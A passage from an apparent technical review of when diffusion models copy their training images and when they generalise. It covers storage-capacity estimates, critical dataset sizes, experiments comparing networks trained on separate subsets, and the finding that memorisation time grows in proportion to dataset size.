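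The rate averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 across model shapes. These models were trained with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of each parameter but raised the average only to 3.83 bits, so the number format was not what limited storage. The figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss the weights that would store the most. On the largest datasets, the models were still below the plateau when training stopped.

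### Lower rates in other networks

*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) found lower rates with a similar method. A vision classifier was trained to assign random labels to synthetic images of coloured rectangles and circles, and its storage levelled off at 1.0 bit per parameter. A time-series forecasting network reached 1.7 bits per parameter on random inputs and targets. Both networks used 16-bit parameters, which set a ceiling of 16 bits per parameter.

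Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a still lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in small transformers trained to give random answers to four-token inputs. Morris and colleagues also used transformers, so the type of network alone cannot explain a gap of more than four times. The tasks also differ in what the network has to store. A random string contains 704 bits, and every token in it is a target. In Song and Ye's experiments and Cheng's classifier, each input has a single label worth a few bits, and the network may use much of its capacity to tell inputs apart. A diffusion model that copies an image reproduces thousands of values per sample, which is closer to storing random strings, but this similarity is only a weak reason to expect the same number of bits per parameter.

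There appears to be no published measurement of bits per parameter for a diffusion model. Cheng's method for the time-series network suggests how to make one. Storing random Gaussian values of variance v with a mean squared error of D takes at least

½ log₂(v/D) bits per value

An error of one quarter of the variance corresponds to 1 bit per value, and one sixty-fourth to 3 bits. For a denoiser, the calculation must also account for the noisy input, which already reveals part of the clean sample. Suppose the training images are pure random values with variance 1. At σ = 1, a denoiser that has stored nothing can reduce the error to 0.5 per value, so v in the formula becomes 0.5. If the denoiser's error on its training images were 0.125, its weights would have to supply at least 1 bit per value, or 3,072 bits for each 32-by-32 colour image.

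### What a borrowed rate implies for images

Until someone makes that measurement, any estimate for diffusion models has to use a rate from another kind of network. At the language-model rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a denoiser with 50 million parameters would store 180 million bits. An uncompressed 32-by-32 colour image takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, so the denoiser could store about 7,300 of them. If each value needs 3 bits after compression, it could store about 19,500.

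| Borrowed rate (bits per parameter) | Network measured | Images held at 8 bits per value | Images held at 3 bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | GPT-style transformers, random strings | 7,300 | 19,500 |
| 1.7 | Time-series network, random targets | 3,500 | 9,200 |
| 1.0 | Vision classifier, random labels | 2,000 | 5,400 |
| 0.785 | Small transformers, random labels | 1,600 | 4,300 |

At one image value per parameter, the same network could store 16,300 images. This assumes that an image value takes exactly as many bits as a parameter can store. In every row of the table, the network is too small to hold all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Storing them all would take 128 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter and 3 bits per image value.

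These numbers assume exact copies, but much rougher copies can pass the nearest-neighbour test. For random Gaussian images, a copy with a mean squared error of 0.2 per value just passes, because it is one third as far from its original as from any other training image. By the formula above, storing a copy with this error takes only 1.16 bits per value, so 180 million bits would hold about 50,000 images instead of 19,500. Rough copies of photographs should need even fewer bits, because most of the variation in a photograph is in its broad shapes and colours. The number of images a network can store therefore depends on how accurate the copies must be, as well as on its capacity in bits.

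A network that has learned what photographs look like needs to store only what distinguishes each one, which leaves room for more images. But that general knowledge also takes up parameters, as does the ability to denoise at many noise levels. None of the random-data experiments measures how a network divides its parameters between these uses.

### When storing samples lowers the training loss

A network large enough to store its training samples will not necessarily do so. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, suggested that a network of limited size copies its training samples when this gives a lower training loss than learning the true distribution. They tested this on artificial data for which they could calculate both losses.

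The data form K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with standard deviation s. The denoiser is the best possible one for a set of M Gaussian clusters, and training adjusts their centres and shared width. With M = K, the denoiser can match the true distribution. With M = N, the number of training samples, it can put a cluster of zero width on each sample and become the empirical optimum. Each centre has d coordinates, so the number of parameters P is about M × d.

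Between these extremes Buchanan and colleagues compared two reference denoisers. The generalising denoiser uses the true clusters. The partly memorising denoiser stores M of the N training samples and forms the weighted average from these alone. Their excess losses over the empirical optimum, at one noise level and for large d, are

- generalising: d × s²σ² / (s² + σ²)
- partly memorising: C × (1 − M/N) × d × s², where C lies between 1 and 2

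The generalising loss is the uncertainty that remains about a clean sample given its cluster and its noisy version. The partly memorising denoiser has almost no excess loss on the M samples it stores. For each of the other samples, it outputs a wrong stored sample or an average of several, and C depends on which it outputs.

The two losses are equal at

M/N = 1 − σ² / (C(s² + σ²))

If M is larger than this, copying gives the lower loss. With s = 1 and σ = 2, the crossover lies between 20% and 60% of the training set, depending on C. At σ = 0.5 it lies between 80% and 90%. When there is little noise, the generalising denoiser is already accurate, so storing samples gives a lower loss only if the network can store nearly all of them.

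Training averages over noise levels, but the crossover remains proportional to N, whatever weight each level receives. Buchanan and colleagues then trained denoisers with different M by gradient descent and recorded the smallest M at which at least half of the generated samples were copies by the nearest-neighbour test. This happened at about M = 0.8N across their settings. In terms of parameters, copying sets in when

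N < 1.25 × P/d

so the critical training-set size is proportional to P. For 50 million parameters and d = 3,072, it would be about 20,300 images, close to the 16,300 of the simple count.

The agreement follows partly from the model's design, because each centre can store exactly one sample, with one parameter per value. The figure of 0.8 also depends partly on fitting, since Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights for the noise levels so that the calculated crossover matched the observed one. On settings left out of the fit, the error was only one or two clusters. The fit supports the proposed mechanism for their cluster models, but a U-Net has no parameters set aside for individual samples. In a second experiment, which used coloured clothing shapes as artificial images, copying again began abruptly as M grew.

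### Exact learning curves for a simple network

A different simplified network, which has no built-in slots, gives nearly the same threshold. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) studies a two-layer network. The first layer multiplies the noisy input by fixed random weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result to produce p features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the p features into d outputs, so the network has P = p × d trainable weights. The data follow a d-dimensional Gaussian.

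George and colleagues calculated the training and test errors exactly in the limit where N, d and p all become large with fixed ratios. At low noise the behaviour changes around N = p, or P/d, because each of the network's d outputs has p adjustable weights with which to fit the N samples. When N is much larger than P/d, the test error is small. When N is much smaller, the training error is small but the test error is high, because the learned score is close to that of the empirical optimum.

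Their result also depends on m, the number of noisy versions of each sample the network trains on. With unlimited versions, the network memorises once P/d exceeds N. With a single version, the test error at low noise is at least a hundred times smaller, and after a peak at P/d = N it falls again as the network grows. Many versions teach the network to point back to the sample from everywhere around it, whereas a single version fixes the output at only one point near the sample. When P/d is below N, more versions help the network generalise. In practice, m grows with every pass through the training set, so a network large enough to memorise the training set becomes more likely to do so the longer it trains.

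George and colleagues checked copying in simulations with m = 50. They added noise about half as strong as the data to training samples, started generation from there, and tested whether the process returned to the same sample. It often did when N was below P/d and never did when N was above P/d. This test makes copying easy to detect, but it does not measure the share of copies among samples generated from pure noise. The theory also assumes a separate network for each noise level, where P is the number of weights in one network, whereas real diffusion models share one network across all levels. For U-Nets trained on Fashion-MNIST, copying increased as N fell relative to P, as in the theory, but those tests did not locate a threshold at P/d.

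### How large a network the empirical optimum needs

Neither of these models says how many parameters a general neural network needs to reproduce the empirical optimum. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives bounds for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a permitted error ε, such a network can approximate the score of the empirical optimum with a number of parameters roughly proportional to N. For the true score, a number that does not depend on N is enough:

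P ∝ ε^(−d/2β), up to logarithmic factors

where β measures how smooth the true distribution is.

The theorem proves only that networks of these sizes are sufficient, although the abstract presents the dependence on N as a requirement. Smaller networks might also work. For images, the bound for the true score is also very large, at about 10^768 parameters with ε = 0.1, β = 2 and d = 3,072. The bounds for the two scores depend differently on N, but the theorem does not show that the true score needs a smaller network at any realistic dataset size.

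At low noise, the score of the empirical optimum must change abruptly between neighbouring training samples, and its greatest slope grows at least as fast as 1/σ⁴ as σ shrinks. In the example with training values −1 and +1, the slope of the score halfway between them is 12 at σ = 0.5 and 9,900 at σ = 0.1. By contrast, the score of a Gaussian with variance 1 never has a slope steeper than 1. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, limits how steep a network's output can be, so it should make copying harder.

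The experiments on network size and weight decay used eight Gaussian clusters in 32 dimensions. Larger networks copied more, and larger training sets reduced copying. With 3,200 samples, both wide networks and light weight decay led to heavy copying and a poor fit to the true distribution. With 10,000 samples, wider networks fitted the distribution better and strong weight decay did harm. The best network width and weight decay therefore depend on the number of training samples, and a restriction that prevents copying on a small dataset removes capacity that would be useful on a larger one.

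In one test, a diffusion transformer was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then a fifth of its attention heads were removed and it was trained a little further. Removing the heads that mattered least at low noise reduced the share of generated images that were copies of training images from 73.8% to 68.6% and slightly improved FID, from 15.5 to 15.1. Removing heads at random reduced the share further, to 66.9%, but worsened FID to 17.1. About two thirds of the output still consisted of copies in both cases, so this transformer probably had much more capacity than it needed for 5,000 images.

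### Networks with room to spare

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, as expected, larger diffusion models kept memorising up to a larger training-set size N on both CIFAR-10 and the LSUN church images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) compared U-Nets of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters and found that larger ones also begin to copy earlier in training.

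Marion and Wu found the same in U-Nets of 3 million to 201 million parameters, and their larger networks also came closer to the true distribution before copying began. They argue that a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain why practical models generalise, because the networks in standard pipelines can memorise their training sets. One of their U-Nets, with 92 million parameters, could store about 30,000 CIFAR-10 images if each parameter stored one value. Trained on only 2,048 images, it still generated new images for a while before it copied its training set, so limited storage cannot have caused that first phase.

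Experiments outside image generation disagree about whether a network fills its capacity before it generalises. When Morris and colleagues replaced random strings with real text, their language models began to generalise only after the data exceeded the models' capacity. Test performance worsened as the dataset approached that size and improved rapidly beyond it. Song and Ye saw a different order in small transformers learning modular division, a kind of whole-number arithmetic with a rule that the network can discover. Some of their models had more than enough capacity to memorise the answers but learned the rule without memorising first.

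Song and Ye explain this by comparing speeds. They measured how long each model took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise random answers with the same information content. The smaller models learned the rule faster, and the larger ones memorised faster. The time to memorise depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

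This gives about 37 passes for data that fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that fill half of it. A network can therefore have ample capacity to memorise a dataset but still learn the general rule first, because memorising takes so long.

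## Experiments that train the same model on larger and larger datasets

Calculations about views and storage put the critical training-set size anywhere from a few thousand images to numbers that no dataset could reach. To find it for a real network, researchers train the same network on subsets of increasing size N. Some count copies among the generated images. Others compare two networks trained on separate subsets, or check how much a generated image changes when one training example is removed. These measurements change at different values of N, because a model can stop copying at a much smaller N than it needs to stop depending on its particular dataset.

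### Counting copies

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, proposed that memorisation and generalisation exclude each other in diffusion models. In supervised learning, a classifier can often fit every training label and still do well on new images, but a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly produces only copies. Yoon and colleagues suggested that a diffusion model generalises when the dataset is too large for a network of its width to memorise.

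Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a widely used image generator with about 56 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They drew 10,000 samples at a time and checked them for copies with the nearest-neighbour test. When they trained on all 50,000 images, they found no copies at any point in training. The memorisation rate stayed close to zero with subsets of 20,000 or 10,000 images, but copies appeared with 5,000 or 2,000.

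To compare networks, they defined a model's effective model memorisation (EMM):

EMM = the largest N at which the average memorisation rate is at least 90%

The average is over training sets of size N from the same source. Training a model at every N is impossible, so Gu and colleagues interpolated between the two nearest sizes they had tried. The 90% cut-off, which has no theoretical basis, marks the largest dataset on which the network still behaves much like the empirical optimum, so copying continues well beyond that size.

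These experiments trained a smaller U-Net for 40,000 epochs, ten times as long as is usual for EDM. The table gives the percentage of generated images that were copies of training images.

| Labels supplied in training | N = 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 60.9 | 34.6 | 17.1 | 9.0 |
| True class (10 classes) | 96.6 | 79.5 | 55.6 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| A different label for each image | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

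Without labels, the EMM is about 1,000 images, and the memorisation rate falls by a factor of ten from that size to N = 5,000. The rate varied by less than 0.2 percentage points across runs with different random seeds, so this variation does not explain the trend.

### Network size and image size

Increasing the network's width setting from 128 to 320 raised the EMM about fourfold, to roughly 5,000 images. The widest network had 219 million parameters, enough to store 71,000 CIFAR-10 images at one value per parameter, so its EMM was only about 7% of that number. The threshold that Buchanan and colleagues found for their cluster models would be about 89,000 images for this network. Their criterion is looser, requiring half the samples to be copies instead of 90%, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For U-Nets, these storage estimates seem to work better as upper limits than as predictions.

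Adding layers had a less regular effect. The EMM rose as Gu and colleagues increased the number of blocks of layers per resolution from two to six, then fell. With twelve blocks, the network had 138 million parameters and an EMM between 1,000 and 2,000. The number of parameters alone therefore does not determine how large a dataset a network will copy.

Image size matters too. Halving the side of an image divides d by four, so a threshold proportional to P/d should quadruple.

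| Image side in pixels | EMM, CIFAR-10 | EMM, FFHQ faces |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | not applicable | 500 to 1,000 |
| 32 | about 1,000 | nearly 4,000 |
| 16 | just over 4,000 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| 8 | about 8,000 | not measured |

In both image sets, the EMM rose at least fourfold at the first halving but only about twofold at the second. At 32 pixels the two sets have the same d, yet their EMMs differ by a factor of almost four. Part of this difference may come from the U-Nets, which were similar but not identical. Faces also vary less than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but variety had only a small effect when Gu and colleagues changed the number of CIFAR-10 classes or mixed in more diverse pictures of dogs.

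Smaller design choices can matter as much as size. At N = 1,000, one standard U-Net design, DDPM++, had a memorisation rate above 90%, while a related design, NCSN++, reached about 45% on the same images. Skip connections in a U-Net carry detail from the early layers directly to the late ones. DDPM++ stayed above 90% with only a single skip connection, at full resolution.

The effect of weight decay supports the argument that copying needs steep functions. At N = 2,000, a weight decay of 0.01 cut the memorisation rate from 60.9% to 35.9%, and 0.05 cut it to 0.03%. FID worsened from 14.4 to 17.0 with a weight decay of 0.01 and to 51.7 with 0.05. Gu and colleagues computed FID against the training subset, so part of the increase reflects the model producing fewer copies, but the rise to 51.7 suggests that the stronger setting also damaged the images.

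### Why meaningless labels cause copying

Class labels raised the memorisation rate, and random labels raised it about as much as true ones. At N = 5,000, when all images shared a single label, about 10% of the model's outputs were copies. When Gu and colleagues gave each image one of 1,000 labels at random, the rate exceeded 90%.

The formula for the empirical optimum explains part of this. When the denoiser receives a label, the best estimate averages only over the training images with that label. With 1,000 random labels on 5,000 images, each average covers about five images, so the network in effect learns 1,000 tiny datasets. If every image has its own label, each average covers only one image.

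Gu and colleagues trained EDM on the full 50,000 images, giving each its own label. After 12,000 epochs, more than 65% of its samples were copies, while the same network trained without labels still produced none. If the labels used in generation were spread evenly, 65% corresponds to about 32,500 different images, or 100 million pixel values, and the network has 56 million parameters. Rough copies can pass the nearest-neighbour test, and storing them at 1.16 bits per pixel value would take about 2.1 bits per parameter, which is less than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured.

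So the unlabelled network had enough storage to copy the images but did not do so. A label may make copying easier to learn because it identifies the image to return at every noise level. Without a label, the network has to work this out from the noisy picture. Labels may also make stored images easier to retrieve, the explanation Gu and colleagues prefer.

Earlier training on a huge dataset does not prevent copying from a small one. Gu and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model already trained on billions of images, and continued training it on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. When the prompts named the class, the memorisation rate was 46.9% with 400 pictures, 10.7% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 2,000. With the same prompt for every picture, the rates were 22.0%, 2.9% and 0.06%. Copying was much rarer with LoRA, a method that adjusts the model through a small set of added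 weights. Its highest rate was 8.8%, with the largest LoRA setting and 400 pictures.

### Rebuilding hidden images

A count of copies covers only the images that a model generates. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) gave a model part of a training image and had it complete the rest. Their masked diffusion model hides values instead of adding Gaussian noise, and learns to fill in the hidden ones. Each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image is one token, with 256 possible settings.

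Models trained on small subsets reconstructed training images faithfully even with 95% of the tokens hidden. The remaining 154 tokens can carry up to 1,229 bits, and singling out one of 50,000 images takes only 15.6. The visible tokens can therefore identify the image, but almost all of its detail has to come from the network. When the models generated images from scratch, the share that were copies of training images also rose as the training set shrank.

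Elgorni and Lucibello set the threshold of the nearest-neighbour test at 1/√3, or 0.58, instead of 1/3, so their rates are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues. They also trained every model for 200,000 steps, so each image in a smaller training set was used more often.

Their simplest model, a single layer of weights, could also memorise. After training on 78 black-and-white handwritten digits, it restored the hidden lower halves of those digits with only a few wrong pixels. A single linear layer in an ordinary diffusion model cannot do this, because it can represent only a Gaussian distribution.

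### Comparing networks trained on separate datasets

If a network has learned only what it could have learned from any large sample of the source, a second network trained on different images from that source should behave the same way. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, using CelebA faces reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. After removing near-duplicates, they drew two non-overlapping subsets and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise, and repeated the experiment with subsets of 1 to 100,000 images.

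For N up to 100, each network reproduced images from its own subset, so the two outputs were unrelated. At N = 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training images but had distorted regions. At N = 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either subset. Results were similar for bedroom photographs, except that at N = 100 the samples were patchworks of training images, much like the mosaics that Kamb and Ganguli describe.

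Even at N = 100,000, the two networks sometimes produced different faces from the same starting noise. In these cases, they followed the same path at first and separated about halfway through generation.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also compared each network's denoising error on training images with its error on new ones. With few training images, the network denoised those images very well and new ones badly. As N grew, the two errors approached each other, and at N = 100,000 they matched at every noise level. Each error is an average over many images and pixels, so two networks with the same error can still make different mistakes.

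Agreement is a stronger test because it compares the outputs themselves. Suppose D₁ and D₂ are denoisers from two independent training sets of the same size, and D̄ is the average denoiser over all such sets. For any noisy image,

average of ‖D₁ − D₂‖² = 2 × variance

average of ‖D₁ − best denoiser‖² = variance + ‖D̄ − best denoiser‖²

The variance is the average squared distance of a single denoiser from D̄, so it measures how much the denoiser depends on its particular dataset. The final term is the squared bias, an error that every training set would produce. If the variance is 0.01 and the squared bias is 0.04, the average squared distance is 0.02 between two denoisers and 0.05 between each of them and the best one. If the variance were zero, the two would agree exactly, but each would still be 0.04 from the best. Generation applies the denoiser many times in succession, so two networks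 can reach nearly the same face only if they agree at most noise levels.

The same formulas show why two denoisers can agree without having learned the right distribution. The bias cancels when one denoiser is subtracted from the other. For example, two networks that ignored their training images and always returned the same grey square would agree perfectly.

Measuring the bias requires the error of the best possible denoiser. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that

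KL(true distribution ‖ learned distribution) ≤ ∫ (error of the network − error of the best denoiser) σ⁻³ dσ

Nobody knows the lowest achievable error for photographs, so the networks were also tested on artificial images for which theory supplies it. On pictures made of smooth regions with smooth edges, the networks came close to the lowest achievable error. They did worse on pictures of a disk that varied only in position, size and brightness. At low noise the best denoiser keeps only the five directions in which such pictures can vary, but a network trained on 100,000 of them also kept other patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. Another test used 100,000 faces with their pixels all scrambled in the same way. The best denoiser would handle these as well as ordinary faces, since it could first undo the scrambling, but the network did much worse. The network's biases suit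 natural photographs, and a large training set did not remove them when the data were of another kind.

### How much of the agreement comes from averages

Two networks could also agree because they have learned only simple properties that all large subsets of the data share. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, traced much of the agreement to the mean image and the covariance of the pixels. They trained a convolutional network and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, all four networks produced similar pictures, closer to one another than to the nearest training images.

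They compared these pictures with the output of the best linear denoiser. Along a direction of variation in which the data have variance λ, this denoiser keeps the fraction

λ / (λ + σ²)

of the difference between the noisy image and the mean. Nothing about the data enters except the mean and the covariance, and these hardly differ between two random sets of 30,000 faces. The linear denoisers therefore gave almost the same pictures for both sets, and their pictures already looked much like those of the four networks. When Wang and colleagues deliberately divided the data so that the two halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

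Their theory also describes what a finite dataset does to the linear denoiser. On average, the denoiser learned from N samples acts like the correct one at a higher noise variance κ, given by

κ = σ² + (κ/N) × Σ λ/(λ + κ)

where the sum runs over all d directions. For data with 3,072 directions of variance 1 and σ = 0.1, the correct denoiser keeps 99% of each direction. With N = 1,000, κ is 2.09 and the learned denoiser keeps about 32% on average, because 1,000 samples cover only a third of the directions. With N = 30,000 it keeps 98.9%. In real images a few directions, such as overall brightness, have most of the variance, so the shortfall affects mainly the weak directions, which contain fine detail. The denoiser treats that detail as noise and pulls the image towards the average.

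The variance between linear denoisers trained on different datasets of N images falls as 1/N once N is large, so doubling N halves the squared difference between two of them. In the generated images, the broad layout begins to match at small N, and the fine detail only at larger N.

Wang and colleagues then trained deep networks on separate subsets of 300 to 30,000 images, for 50,000 steps each. On 64-by-64-pixel faces, U-Nets trained on up to 1,000 images largely reproduced them. With 3,000 or more, the samples were no closer to the network's own subset than to the other subset. The faces generated after training on 3,000 images were smooth and resembled an average face, as the linear theory predicts, and this effect disappeared at around 30,000.

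Agreement between subsets kept improving with N after copying stopped, but mostly in the broad layout. Differences in finer detail stayed the same or grew. For 1,000 starting noises at N = 30,000, the theory only weakly predicted which would give the most different pairs of faces (rank correlation 0.33), and the differences were much larger than it predicted. So at N = 30,000, what deep networks learn beyond the mean and covariance still varied noticeably with the dataset, even though they had stopped copying.

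### Removing one training example

A direct way to measure how much a model depends on one image is to retrain the model without it. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) defined the counterfactual radius of a generated image as the largest change caused by leaving out any one unit of training data, with the starting noise held fixed. A unit can be a single image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist.

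Training a new model for every missing unit would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built ensembles, groups of diffusion models whose predictions they average. Each unit gets a different code of zeros and ones, which determines which members of the ensemble train on it. To remove a unit, they switch off every member that trained on it. Because the codes all have the same number of ones, every other unit still has at least one active member that trained on it. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, their earlier preprint from 2024, used 22 members for most ensembles, which is enough to give up to 705,432 units different codes.

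Researchers trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections of digits, clothing, photographs, faces and artworks. The average counterfactual radius fell as a power of the dataset size. This fit explained 85% of the variation when distance was measured between pixels, and 59% when it was measured with OpenCLIP, a network that compares what images depict. The radius also fell when the unit was a person or an artist.

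This decline could occur simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To check, Dai and Gifford divided handwritten digits into 96 groups, so that leaving out one group always removed about 1% of the data. The radius still fell between N = 256 and N = 8,192. It also fell between 10,627 and 162,770 faces when the ensembles were trained on every face equally often.

Switching off the ensemble members trained on a unit can change the image for reasons unrelated to that unit. If half the members were trained on it, removing it also removes half the networks, which may differ from the rest in other ways. This could inflate the radius most at small N, where networks trained on different subsets differ most. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test by retraining. They trained 1,282 models on 256 or 1,024 digits, almost always with one image left out, and found a smaller radius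 with 1,024 digits than with 256. This supports the direction of the effect, but only for small sets of simple images.

A small radius is also compatible with copying. If a dataset contains two nearly identical versions of a picture, the model may still reproduce the picture when either one is removed. Dai and Gifford suggest that this kind of redundancy, spread over the whole dataset, makes single examples dispensable.

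The experiments also show that the training image most similar to a generated picture may have had little influence on it. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, one generated picture was closest to a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but leaving all of Jones's works out of the training set hardly changed it. A model trained on only 1,336 artworks generated a picture closest to a painting of a man in prayer attributed to Robert Campin, and leaving out Campin's works changed it considerably. Across the ensembles, the share of similarity-based attributions that proved false rose with dataset size.

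### Why critical sizes do not transfer

| Study | Images | Training length | Copying | Dependence on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 40,000 epochs | 92% at 1,000, 9% at 5,000 | not measured |
| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | Faces, 80×80 | 1,000 epochs | copies up to 100, distorted at 1,000 | nearly identical outputs at 100,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Faces, 64×64 | 50,000 steps | mostly copies up to 1,000, no sign at 3,000 | still falling at 30,000 |
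| Dai and Gifford | Seven collections | varies | not measured | falls from 256 to 162,770 |

In every study that measured both copying and dependence on the dataset, copying stopped at a smaller N than dependence did. Wang and colleagues used the same networks for both measurements and found a gap of at least tenfold. Their finding is more reliable than any comparison between rows, because the rows differ in network, image size and training.

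The thresholds in the rows also have different definitions. Gu and colleagues report the dataset size at which 90% of samples are copies, while Wang and colleagues look for the size at which samples are no closer to the training images than to other images. The CIFAR-10 network's limit is about 1,000 by the first measure and would be above 5,000 by the second, since 9% of its samples were still copies at 5,000.

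Even with a common definition, a threshold would apply only to one combination of network and data. Gu and colleagues found that it changed with network width, skip connections, labels, image size and the kind of picture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used images from 20 to 160 pixels a side and enlarged the U-Net in proportion to the number of pixels. Larger images needed more training data to close the gap between training and test error, but the amount needed rose much less from 80 to 160 pixels than from 40 to 80. No fixed number of images or fixed ratio of parameters to pixels describes all of these results.

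The threshold also depends on training length. At N = 1,000, Gu and colleagues showed their network each CIFAR-10 image 40,000 times, while Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed theirs each face 1,000 times. The shorter training may be one reason the face network still distorted its training images at that size. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* reports that the training time needed for memorisation grows in proportion to N, so a dataset large enough to prevent memorisation in a short run may be too small in a longer one.

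## Experiments on training time: when copying begins

The memorisation time is the number of training steps after which a model begins to generate copies of its training images. If it grows with the dataset size N, a network can be large enough to memorise its whole training set and still generate only new images, as long as training stops early enough. Two groups measured it independently in 2025, and both found it roughly proportional to N.

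### Two times in one training run

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 by 32 pixels (d = 1,024). Each training step used 512 images, or the whole set if it was smaller. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 faces, compared them with 10,000 test faces by FID, and counted copies with the nearest-neighbour test.

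For a network with 4 million parameters, FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 steps at every N. It then stayed flat, and the model generated no copies until the number of steps reached about 300 times the number of training images:

- good samples: after about 100,000 steps
- first copies: after about 300 × N steps

Between these two times, the model generates new images at its best quality. By these figures, both times equal 100,000 steps at N ≈ 333, so there is a gap between them only for larger training sets. The gap lasts from 100,000 to about 307,000 steps with 1,024 faces, and until about 9.8 million steps with 32,768 faces. In one run with 1,024 faces, none of the model's output was copied at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% was at 1.62 million steps.

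The upper end for 32,768 faces is less certain. Even after 11 million steps, the network's error on test images stayed close to its error on training images. If each parameter stored one pixel value, this network could hold only about 3,900 such faces, so it may be too small to copy a set this large however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect every network to have such a limit, and they distinguish it from the delay that protects smaller datasets from being copied.

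They also tracked the denoising error at one low noise level (σ ≈ 0.14). The errors on training and test images fell together at first, then the test error rose while the training error kept falling. This split happened at a training time that was also proportional to N. Copies always appeared after the split, because a network has to come quite close to the empirical optimum before it reproduces training images.

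Across networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, the training time needed to generate good samples and the time at which copying begins were both inversely proportional to width. By that rule, the largest network would generate good samples after about 47,000 steps and copies after about 150 steps per training image. Because both times shrank by the same factor, the dataset size N above which good samples appear before copies stayed roughly the same.

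Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions, where they could estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the generated and the true distribution. The divergence fell nearly to zero after a training time that did not depend on N, then rose again when copying began, at a time proportional to N. These runs used gradient descent with momentum. Adam, the optimiser that most diffusion models use, shortened both times, but copying still began at a time proportional to N.

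### Is repetition the cause?

With 512 images in each step, 300 steps per image means that every image has appeared about 154,000 times when copying begins, whatever the value of N. Perhaps a network copies an image once it has processed it often enough, and a larger dataset delays copying only because each image appears less often.

To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on sets of 128 to 512 faces and used every image in every step, so after a given number of steps each image had appeared equally often in all the runs. If repetition set the memorisation time, copying should have begun at the same step for every N. Instead, the starting step increased in proportion to N. If copying begins after 300 steps for each image in the set, a network would process each face about 38,000 times before copying begins with a set of 128, and about 154,000 times with a set of 512. The cluster experiments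 also used the whole dataset in every step and gave the same result up to N = 4,096.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) reached the same conclusion by varying the batch size, the number of samples used in each step. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 128 samples, in batches of 8 to 128. The memorisation time hardly changed, although each sample was used sixteen times as often per step with the largest batch as with the smallest.

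By contrast, the CIFAR-10 experiments of Marion and Wu fit the repetition account. Their U-Nets began copying after a number of steps inversely proportional to the batch size, so each image had appeared about the same number of times by then, whatever the batch size. Their batches held 16 to 128 images, at most a sixteenth of the smallest dataset, whereas the tests with faces used the whole dataset at every step. None of these studies varied the batch size from a few images up to the whole dataset in a U-Net, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Repetition alone cannot explain the full-batch results, but it may matter when batches are small. In all three studies, the memorisation time grew in proportion to N at a fixed batch size.

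### Why individual samples take longer to fit

Bonnaire and colleagues explained the delay using George and colleagues' two-layer network, in which training changes only the weights on p fixed random features.

Training this network follows a linear equation with an exact solution. The solution depends on a p-by-p matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of features, averaged over noisy versions of the training samples. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of features that the network learns independently of the others. Its eigenvalue λ sets the speed:

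remaining error = initial error × e^(−cλτ)

The constant c is the same for every combination. If cλ is 1 for one combination and 0.01 for another, after 5 units of time 0.7% of the error remains in the first and 95% in the second.

When N and p are much larger than d, and p is much larger than N, the eigenvalues fall into groups:

- d large eigenvalues, each roughly p/d, which do not depend on N;
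- N small eigenvalues, each roughly p/N;
- the remaining p − N − d eigenvalues, whose combinations change neither the training error nor the test error.

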